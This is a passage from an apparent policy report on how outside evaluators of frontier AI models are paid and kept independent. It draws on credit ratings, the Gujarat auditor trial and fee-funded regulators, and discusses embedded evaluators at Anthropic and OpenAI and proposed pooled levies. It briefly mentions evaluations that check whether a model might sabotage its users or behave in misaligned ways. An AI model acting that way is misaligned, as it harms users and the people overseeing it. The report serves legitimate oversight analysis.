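Credit ratings provide better evidence about the effect of who pays. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and until about 1970 investors paid for their work. Moody's then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once both charged issuers, the difference disappeared. The effect was larger for bonds likely to bring in higher fees.

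By the 2000s the credit rating agencies were earning large fees from securities built out of home loans. A few banks arranged much of this business, and a bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it rated that highly in 2006.

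This failure was partly due to the agencies' models, which underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) found that a leading agency often gave better ratings than its own model supported. More competition does not seem to have helped. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings from the two large agencies became more generous and less informative as a third, Fitch, gained market share. This is a warning for proposals that rely on competition among private verifiers to improve AI evaluation.

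Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle American claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. Both agencies still charge issuers. Frontier AI evaluation resembles the rating of mortgage securities more than ordinary financial auditing, because a few large clients provide most of the work and the method relies heavily on judgement.

### The Gujarat trial

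The strongest evidence that auditors' incentives change their findings comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required factories with high potential for pollution to commission regular environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, whose report went to the state regulator.

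Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into a group of 233 under new rules and a control group of 240 under the old ones. The trial lasted two years. The new rules changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a price agreed with the factory.
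- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and the auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

In the earlier example's terms, random assignment and central payment removed most of the fees at stake (F), repeat measurements raised the chance of exposure (q), and pay for accuracy raised the cost of exposure (C).

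Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once were more truthful under the new ones, which is strong evidence that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

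Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Honest reports led to these cuts, presumably because factories feared how the regulator would use the reports.

The result supports removing developers' control over evaluators' pay, but the four changes were made together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. A legislature that copied only the central payment might get much less than an 80% improvement. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do roughly the same job. With perhaps six frontier AI developers and a handful of evaluators, random assignment could send a specialist in deceptive behaviour to assess whether a model helps users build biological weapons. A lottery among evaluators qualified for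 each type of risk would be more sensible, but it might have only two or three entrants.

Repeat measurement is also harder for an AI model than for a chimney, which engineers can test again against the same legal limit within weeks. Two evaluators may disagree about a model because they used different methods or because the developer changed it between tests. A second evaluator could still re-examine the records from a random fifth of assessments. If it always caught leniency in those, a 20% chance of exposure would rise to 36%, and the loss needed to deter an evaluator from being lenient to protect $10 million in fees would fall from $50 million to about $28 million.

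Finally, the Gujarat regulator could punish factories. An honest evaluation of an AI model has less effect where no authority can act on it, so AI developers may not improve their behaviour as the factories did, even if reporting becomes more honest.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried two different ways of bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. One is its agreement with Accenture, announced on 18 September 2026, under which Accenture's AI business Faculty will lead the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run.

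An investment is not necessarily a fee, so the $1 billion does not tell us what Accenture will earn. Even a large fee would matter less to Accenture than to a small evaluator. Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year, and $100 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.14% of it. By that measure it could afford to lose the contract, and it has an enormous reputation to protect. Andersen had similar advantages. (Accenture was Andersen's consulting arm until the two separated in 2000.)

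Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem for independence than the evaluation fee. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models and a dedicated group would help clients adopt them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture has a reason to learn about faults that could harm its clients, but it could report them to Anthropic privately. Paying for the evaluation from a pooled fund would not remove this conflict.

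Anthropic pays METR no fee under the arrangement it announced on 15 October. METR planned to use its own money, most of which comes from donors. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

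METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, METR (2026) received the full text and publicly assessed the company's redactions.

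Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require limited redactions |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

In October, METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in the first tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after that review. CNA reports that all of Anthropic's partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, which is paid directly and has other commercial ties, therefore has less freedom to publish than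 METR.

A first-tier review can improve a developer's safety work, but outsiders learn less from its publication than they might think. If ten evaluators completed reviews and the developer blocked the three unfavourable ones, the public would see seven favourable reports and no sign of disagreement. Outsiders would need at least a list of every review that evaluators had begun.

Some evidence suggests that METR can criticise Anthropic without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. By then, however, public pressure after the Hugging Face attack had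 made outside evaluation much more valuable to Anthropic.

METR's own money may also have helped it negotiate, since an evaluator that does not need a fee can more easily refuse bad terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Still, Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires the company to keep working with it. If donors value METR partly for its access to the leading companies, losing that access could eventually reduce its donations too.

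### OpenAI's contracts and the three dismissals

On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published principles for their work, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such delays because early publication can help attackers. But a delay without a fixed limit would let a developer postpone an embarrassing finding until after a release.

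In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both accounts of what happened.

Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Wang said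 OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust". They also agreed with the researchers' recommendations on outside evaluation and said contracts with assessors were nearly complete. METR declined to comment. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but public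 opinion is poor evidence about a confidential investigation, and OpenAI did not describe the other misconduct.

The dispute matters to evaluators whichever account is true, because they depend on employees to explain records and point out what is missing, and those employees need to know what they may safely discuss. If its own account is right, OpenAI needed clearer rules or better enforcement, but if the researchers are right, the remaining staff may be much less willing to talk to evaluators.

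The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. It did not do so completely. On 16 November, OpenAI announced METR as one of four assessors, with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, and the two had not yet agreed the details of a second assessment.

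The other agreements vary a good deal. According to thezvi, Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests independence, but the prospect of such a sale would be a much stronger temptation than any evaluation fee.

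Apollo may publish a finding based on conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

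Critics focused on the assessors' access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of an assessor's team.

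OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and OpenAI's published protocols include procedures for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Korbak was not persuaded and said OpenAI was quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

The agreements improve on testing a finished model from outside, because the assessors can examine training data and unreleased models. But the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which a compliance auditor would check first.

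### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations that assess AI, set out five conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

The first condition is meaningful independence. Evaluators should control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. The second condition is that developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.

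The third condition is that evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the developer's board. The process for redacting their reports should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including lawsuits and loss of funding. The fifth requires that evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data, and that they can talk privately with staff.

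Accenture does not meet the first condition, because it has other significant business with Anthropic. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the full list, though Anthropic's ban on sharing model architecture goes beyond the exceptions to access in the letter. OpenAI's November agreements involve several organisations that have different expertise, as the second condition requires, but fall well short of the fifth.

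The ban on payments that depend on findings does not fully protect an evaluator's independence. Even if a contract pays $3 million whatever the evaluator concludes, the evaluator may expect no second contract after an unfavorable conclusion. The fourth condition addresses this by requiring funding that continues after an unflattering report. In the formula above, such funding reduces F, which helps even when exposure is unlikely. This condition is also the hardest for a developer to meet alone, since a company that promises to keep paying its critics can change its mind. The main alternatives are independent donors, pooled funds and compulsory fees.

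The signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and many academics with no evaluation business. They also include the heads of Vals AI, Humane Intelligence and Transluce, and a member of METR's policy staff. Several signatories would gain if developers gave outside evaluators more work and better terms, and conditions that exclude large consultancies would also remove some of their competitors. This doesn't make the conditions wrong, and most have close parallels in financial auditing.

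### Whether donors compromise evaluators too

Evaluators that refuse developers' money may still depend on people with a stake in the developers. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that this is true of many members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He says that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an oil industry evaluator with similar connections to BP and Shell.

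Much of this money comes from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charitable giving where it will do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

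The reply addresses payments from companies, but only partly addresses funding linked to their investors. Schmidt Sciences has supported METR, and its co-founder Eric Schmidt took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Some staff at the trading firm Jane Street have given to METR, and the firm has invested in Anthropic.

Consider a donor who gives an evaluator $10 million a year and owns $1 billion of a developer's shares. A report that reduced the developer's value by 2% would cost the donor $20 million, twice the annual gift, so the donor would have a financial reason to prefer a gentler evaluator. Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that certain donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This removes the personal profit, but a charity that holds the shares still has more to give away when their price rises.

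The donor's investment could affect a finding, however, only if the donor cared more about the share price than about the risk, and the evaluator anticipated this and adjusted its report. The donor's conflict of interest is real but probably weaker than that of a developer that commissions an assessment, because the developer has a direct interest in passing, while the donor has chosen to fund a search for dangers. This is especially so where no single donor supplies most of the budget.

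Donors could also push evaluators in the opposite direction. People who give money because they fear catastrophe may find alarming results more convincing, and evaluators may notice which results attract support. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that incentives already favour dramatic demonstrations of what a model can do over duller work on how often it misbehaves. He also notes that the same donors often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluation, so those groups can appear to be lobbying for the evaluators' income. Critics can point to METR's funding to argue either that it is too close to Anthropic or that it exaggerates the danger, which suggests that the funding alone does not show which way its findings lean.

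Staff moves are harder to avoid than investments. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had finished. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community is small and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, because an evaluator who has never trained a large model may miss faults that a former developer would recognise.

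METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, contains a sensible test. METR should write down each staff member's potential conflicts and contribution to an assessment, then consider whether publishing this information would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less. The weakness is that METR decides the answer itself. Publishing the disclosures with each report would let readers apply the test themselves. An evaluator could also exclude people with close ties to a developer from work on that developer, but METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it cannot exclude many and still assemble a qualified team.

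Free computing deserves the same disclosure. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had provided computing credits for evaluation research. METR cannot spend the credits on salaries, so they are a weaker inducement than cash, but an evaluator that could not afford to run its tests without them would still have a reason to avoid losing them.

Leicht suggests making evaluators more like ordinary businesses, separate from campaigners, with governments and civil society groups deciding what to commission. This would answer the complaint about sister organisations. But the evaluators would not be independent if most of their fees still came from a few developers, and investors might add to the pressure to keep those clients. The evidence for bias is much stronger when the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor, as in Gujarat and the bond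 market, than when a donor with an indirect interest does. A philanthropic evaluator with several unconnected donors, published conflicts of interest and the right to criticise redactions is therefore more credible than one funded by developers' fees, although its donors can lose interest and stop giving.

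## Pooled funds and compulsory fees

A pooled fund is an alternative to donations that uses the developers' own money. Several payers contribute, and an administrator that none of them controls spends the money. The contribution is a levy if a rule sets it and companies must pay it. Auditors in the Gujarat trial worked under similar conditions, since researchers assigned them at random and paid them centrally.

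### Separating payment from choice

Suppose ten developers each pay $10 million a year into a fund. When one of them trains a new model, the administrator chooses an evaluator and pays it $3 million. If the evaluator finds a serious problem, the developer has no contract to cancel and still owes its $10 million. The fees the developer can withhold (F in the earlier formula for leniency) fall almost to zero, so even a small chance of exposure should deter the evaluator from leniency.

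This works only if the administrator also makes the choice, since a developer could otherwise pick a lenient evaluator at the fund's expense.

| Decision | Developer-pays contract | Pooled fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | The assessed developer | All covered developers, perhaps with donors or government |
| Who sets the budget | The developer, by negotiation | The administrator, ideally with a public body's approval |
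| Who assigns the evaluator | The developer | The administrator or an independent committee |
| What triggers payment | Whatever the contract specifies | Finished stages of work, whatever the findings |
| Who can appeal | Either party, under the contract | The developer, on narrow grounds such as a conflict of interest |

A developer could still obstruct an evaluator it did not choose, so besides money, a pool needs a law or a binding agreement that gives evaluators access.

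### The design by Kalkar and colleagues

The most detailed plan for such a fund is Kalkar and colleagues' November 2026 proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs). They want legislation that makes companies pay in advance and allows the fund to take legal action against those that don't. Frontier developers would pay first, and businesses that use AI would contribute as the market grew. Each company's fee would depend on the expected work, based on factors such as how many model families it has, how much they change and how complex they are to assess. A sliding scale would keep the fee affordable for smaller companies.

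A public oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs. The fund administrator would operate under that body but have separate governance, with no seats for companies or IVOs. Another publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year.

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. Kalkar and colleagues do not say how large each should be, so the amounts below are only illustrative and assume a fund of $100 million.

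| Account | What it pays for | Example ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned assessments and monitoring | 65 |
| Protected reserve | Repeat assessments, retests and responses to incidents | 15 |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Grants for reusable methods, training and tests of evaluators' skill | 10 |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across companies | 2 |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, audits and appeals | 8 |

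If each assessment cost $3 million, the core account would pay for 21 and the reserve could repeat up to five of them. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat, so an evaluator would know that someone else might check its work. The third account would pay for evaluation capacity between assessments, which project funding rarely does.

To assign an assessment, the administrator would invite qualified IVOs to submit bids setting out their methods, staff and access needs. An independent committee, whose members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict of interest, would oversee the choice. It would first reject bids that were technically weak or insecure, and compare prices only among the rest. It would also consider the oversight body's reviews of each IVO's earlier work. Screening bids before comparing prices addresses the risk that buyers who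 cannot judge quality will choose the cheapest evaluator.

The developer could object to the chosen IVO by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not name a replacement. It could also comment on the technical requirements before bidding opened, but would have no vote on the award.

The IVO would receive payment in stages, for example when it finished collecting data, delivered evidence that others could inspect, and submitted its final assessment. The administrator would check that certified evaluators did the work and followed the approved plan, but it would not see the findings, which might influence its later decisions. An IVO would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures, so it would have no financial reason to exaggerate either.

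These incentives are weaker in one respect than those in Gujarat, where auditors eventually earned more for accurate readings. An IVO that followed a poor plan perfectly would be paid in full. Paying for accuracy would be difficult, though, because a second evaluation of a model is rarely reliable enough to grade the first. The design instead relies on the oversight body to notice poor work and give fewer assignments to the IVOs that produce it.

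Payment in stages could also exclude small evaluators. Suppose a $3 million assessment takes four months and the first payment arrives after two. The evaluator must spend about $1.5 million before it receives anything, which an organisation without reserves cannot do. Paying each winning bidder an advance would solve this, though a bidder might fail to finish the work.

Two of the paper's four authors work for Humane Intelligence, which could bid for such money. But their design bars evaluators from governing the fund and would subject them to more scrutiny than they face now.

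### How much a levy would raise

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) offers a simpler proposal, in which frontier developers would voluntarily contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each pay about $10 million to $50 million, which the proposal compares to the average audit fees of large American companies. Philanthropists could add to the fund.

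An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would select and pay the assessors. It would set minimum standards for their experience and security, and rotate any assessor that worked with only one developer. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference. They say less than Kalkar and colleagues about how the administrator would make each choice, and their fund would have no legal power to collect money.

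Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. A levy on that spending at the 0.05% rate could raise about $363 million, roughly 44 times METR's spending in 2024 and five times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026.

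This figure is on the high side because the $725 billion also covers ordinary cloud computing, offices and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The table shows what would remain if only part of the spending counted and 65% of the fund went to core verification, as in the example above.

| Share of spending that counts | Fund ($ million) | Assessments at $3 million | Or deep evaluations at $20 million |
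|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 363 | 78 | 11 |
| 75% | 272 | 58 | 8 |
| 50% | 181 | 39 | 5 |
| 25% | 91 | 19 | 2 |

Even if only a quarter of the spending counted, the levy would almost cover two $3 million assessments a year for each of ten developers. It would not cover two deep evaluations for each developer, which would cost $400 million in total before other expenses. The rate is therefore generous for moderate assessments but too low for the most thorough ones, and a legislature would need to decide which kind to fund before setting a rate.

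Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the fee. A developer that rents its computing power may own few data centres and would pay little, while its provider would pay a great deal. The provider might recover some of the money through higher prices, but a fee based on AI revenue or on computing used for training would charge the developer directly.

The fund would also rise and fall with investment. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, which would have raised $205 million, so the fund would have grown by 77% in a year. Evaluators could not train specialists that quickly. If investment then halved, they would have to dismiss staff while existing models still needed monitoring. The workload fees that Kalkar and colleagues propose should be steadier because a model needs about the same assessment whether or not its developer is building data centres.

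### What happened in other industries

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several earlier arrangements. The two most important differences among them are whether the law forces companies to pay and who controls the money afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Is payment compulsory? | Who controls the money or the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), US | Public companies and broker-dealers | Yes | The board, under the Securities and Exchange Commission |
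| Drug user fees, US | Pharmaceutical companies | Yes | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Skilled-person reviews, UK | The financial firm under review | Yes, when the regulator orders one | The regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer |
| Health Effects Institute, US | The government and vehicle manufacturers | No, for manufacturers | The institute, with independent research and review committees |
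| Oversight Board | Meta | No | Trustees |
| International Accord | Clothing brands | Only after they sign | The Accord's own secretariat |

The PCAOB shows that a compulsory fee can produce a large, dependable income. Congress created it after Enron's collapse, and its 2025 budget was about $400 million. But the fee pays for inspecting auditors, not for audits. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB is a precedent for collecting the money and checking evaluators' work, but not for assigning evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose the same role for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" in AI.

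Inspection seems to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments kept it out. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a company might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Even so, the PCAOB estimated that about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 lacked sufficient evidence for the auditor's opinion, though it chooses many audits because they look risky. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, paid $50 million in 2019 in a case that partly concerned its use of leaked lists of audits due for inspection. An AI fund that planned surprise checks would need to keep its own inspection lists secret.

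Drug user fees provide the best evidence on both benefits and side effects. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's review of new drugs. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (US General Accounting Office, 2002) reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster access saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn led to the loss of at most 56,000.

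The FDA accepted review deadlines in return for the fees. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. The agency negotiates its goals with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years, so companies can influence how long reviewers have even when they cannot influence a particular decision. An AI levy should therefore not give developers a role in setting the timetable.

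Since 2017, Congress has set the FDA's drug fees so that about 80% of the revenue comes from annual charges on marketed drugs and 20% from new applications. Annual charges are easier to predict. An AI fund that charged mainly for each new model would earn least when developers paused their releases, even though their internal models might still be dangerous.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a firm to pay for a review by a "skilled person", appointed by either the regulator or the firm. One such review found widespread mistreatment of struggling business customers at Royal Bank of Scotland, which shows that a reviewer can criticise the company that pays. The regulator declined to publish the full report, but a parliamentary committee released it in 2018. The regulator then concluded that it lacked the power to discipline the bank's managers. Even if a fund pays for an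 honest report, there may be no one with the power to act on it.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has relied on joint funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Separate committees choose the research and review the results. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths and that industry critics had challenged. The reanalysis largely confirmed the link, even though stricter pollution rules could be expensive for the manufacturers. This is only one case, but it was a hard test of the institute's independence.

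Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove or keep posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, and trustees must agree before any contract ends. The board has overturned Meta in most of the cases it has decided, so the funding does not seem to have deterred it from ruling against the company. But the trust depends on Meta for further contributions, and Meta still makes the wider policy decisions. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme without consulting the board. A trust could similarly protect an AI evaluator's salary while the developer moved important decisions outside the evaluator's remit.

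The International Accord began in 2013 after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Brands voluntarily signed a legally binding agreement to fund factory inspections on a sliding scale, and could not easily stop paying once they had signed. Unions used the agreement's arbitration clause to win a $2.3 million settlement from one brand. By 2019 the Accord itself reported that factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards its first inspections found.

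Among these cases, compulsory fees or binding contracts were the most reliable sources of money, and separate committees or trustees protected findings best. Kalkar and colleagues propose combining compulsory payment with assigning a private evaluator to each company, which none of these cases did. The Gujarat trial tested that combination more directly, though with far simpler measurements.

### The AI Safety Fund and Anthropic's preference

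AI companies have pooled money before. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund, with initial commitments of more than $10 million. The corporate contributors were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund gives grants to researchers, including those developing new evaluation methods, but does not commission regular assessments of its contributors' models.

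The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first. By mid-2025 the Forum was managing it directly, so an association of the contributing companies now controls the money. That matters less for research grants, but it is a poor model for a fund that has to choose the companies' evaluators. It is unclear how much money remains. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Forum could start the fund they propose by expanding the AI Safety Fund. This would require restoring independent management and adding far more money, since the original $10 million is less than 3% of the $363 million in the levy calculation.

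In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. It mentions a common industry fund as one option. It also suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random, especially in high-stakes cases. These ideas are close to those of Kalkar and colleagues, although Anthropic presents pooled funding and random assignment as possibilities, not firm requirements.

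Three months later, Anthropic nevertheless agreed to pay Accenture directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and The Straits Times reports that the company also cited the work's importance and urgency.

This explanation is partly reasonable, since one company cannot create an industry-wide pool. But Anthropic could have put the money in a trust and let trustees choose the evaluator, as Meta did for content appeals. Preferring a fund that doesn't exist costs Anthropic nothing yet. It would give much better evidence of its commitment by supporting a specific levy, or by making a binding promise to contribute once two or three competitors did.

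### Dependence on fees

A fund that depends on developers' money may become reluctant to harm them. If four companies supply the whole budget, at least one supplies a quarter or more, and the administrator will have reason to worry if that company threatens to leave or is losing money. The administrator could also come to see its job as keeping contributors happy, as critics say fee-funded regulators do.

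Companies that are legally required to pay can't threaten to leave. Kalkar and colleagues would also require reserves to cover a fall in income. A reserve worth one year's spending would give evaluators time to finish their work and the legislature time to adjust the fee. The drug fees suggest that the remaining danger is periodic renegotiation. A levy with no expiry date, set by a public body after open consultation, would give companies fewer chances to trade money for easier terms.

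Some objections concern where the money comes from, regardless of who controls it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that no industry money should fund the process of deciding what counts as "safe", though companies could pay for shared testing infrastructure. The third account in Kalkar and colleagues' design comes close to breaking this rule, because a method that evaluators share can easily become the standard. Donors or taxpayers could fund the standards while the levy paid for assessments. METR, which refuses money from AI companies, would have to decide whether its policy allowed payments from a compulsory fund. METR could reasonably accept them, because they resemble tax revenue more than a client's fee.

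### Political control

Replacing a developer's influence over evaluators with a government's may not make them more independent. A politician who wanted a company's model released could appoint a friendly administrator, and one who disliked a company could order repeated assessments of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of American federal agencies and increased partisan influence over them.

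The PCAOB's history supports this concern. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the law gave board members too much protection from dismissal. The Securities and Exchange Commission removed one chairman in 2021 and asked another to leave in 2025. That year the House of Representatives also voted to abolish the board and transfer its work to the Commission, but the Senate did not agree.

The Federation's solution is a federal clearinghouse that accredits private auditors and assigns them to companies, while the auditors reach their own conclusions. Political appointees would then have to influence many separate organisations to control the findings. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body could sit outside government, which would protect it from political changes and public-sector pay limits. But a private body can compel payment only if legislators give it that power, which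 they can also take away. Publishing every assignment and the reasons for it would make interference easier to detect. Political control is still the hardest of these objections to answer in the United States, and it is a good reason to keep funding some evaluators through private donations.

### Competition law

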